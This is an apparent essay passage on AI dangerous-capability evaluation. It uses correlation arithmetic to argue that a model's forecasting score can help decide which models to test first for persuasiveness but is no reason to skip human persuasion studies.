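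An inference from one skill to another gets weaker with each intermediate step. If forecasting correlates at 0.7 with social modelling, social modelling correlates at 0.7 with persuasiveness, and forecasting and persuasiveness have no other connection, they correlate at only 0.49. An average forecaster then has a 13% chance of being very persuasive. Each 0.7 correlation is fairly strong, but together they don't justify skipping the persuasion test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes its title from this problem.

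These calculations compare models only with one another, but a developer cares about whether a model is persuasive enough to be dangerous. If the danger threshold were the average persuasiveness of current models, half of the models with average forecasting scores would exceed it, whatever the correlation. A threshold that low may be realistic, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI already out-persuades elite debaters in typed conversation. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low forecasting score that a model isn't dangerously persuasive.

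It is still reasonable to use forecasting as one cheap signal among several, because a developer with dozens of versions of a model can't run a human study on each. A model picked at random has a 16% chance of being very persuasive. At a correlation of 0.7, a model that forecasts one standard deviation above average has about twice that chance, so it makes sense to test that model first. Even at 0.4, its chance is 26%. A sudden improvement on social questions but not on non-social ones would be another good reason to run a negotiation or persuasion test early. In Payne's simulated crises, the models' forecasts also help to explain their moves, which a win record alone cannot do.

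How much a forecasting score helps predict persuasiveness depends on what the developer already knows. Most developers will have an index of general capability. If that index correlates at 0.5 with persuasiveness, it accounts for 25% of the variation. Adding a forecasting score that has a partial correlation of 0.3 with persuasiveness, controlling for the index, would raise this to 32%. The gain is worthwhile if the forecasting test costs almost nothing to run. If the partial correlation is close to zero, the developer can use the index alone.

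It makes sense to test a model with human participants sooner if it forecasts well, but never to skip the test because it forecasts poorly. There is little reason to skip it for a model that is about to go on sale, because paying participants costs very little compared with training a frontier model.
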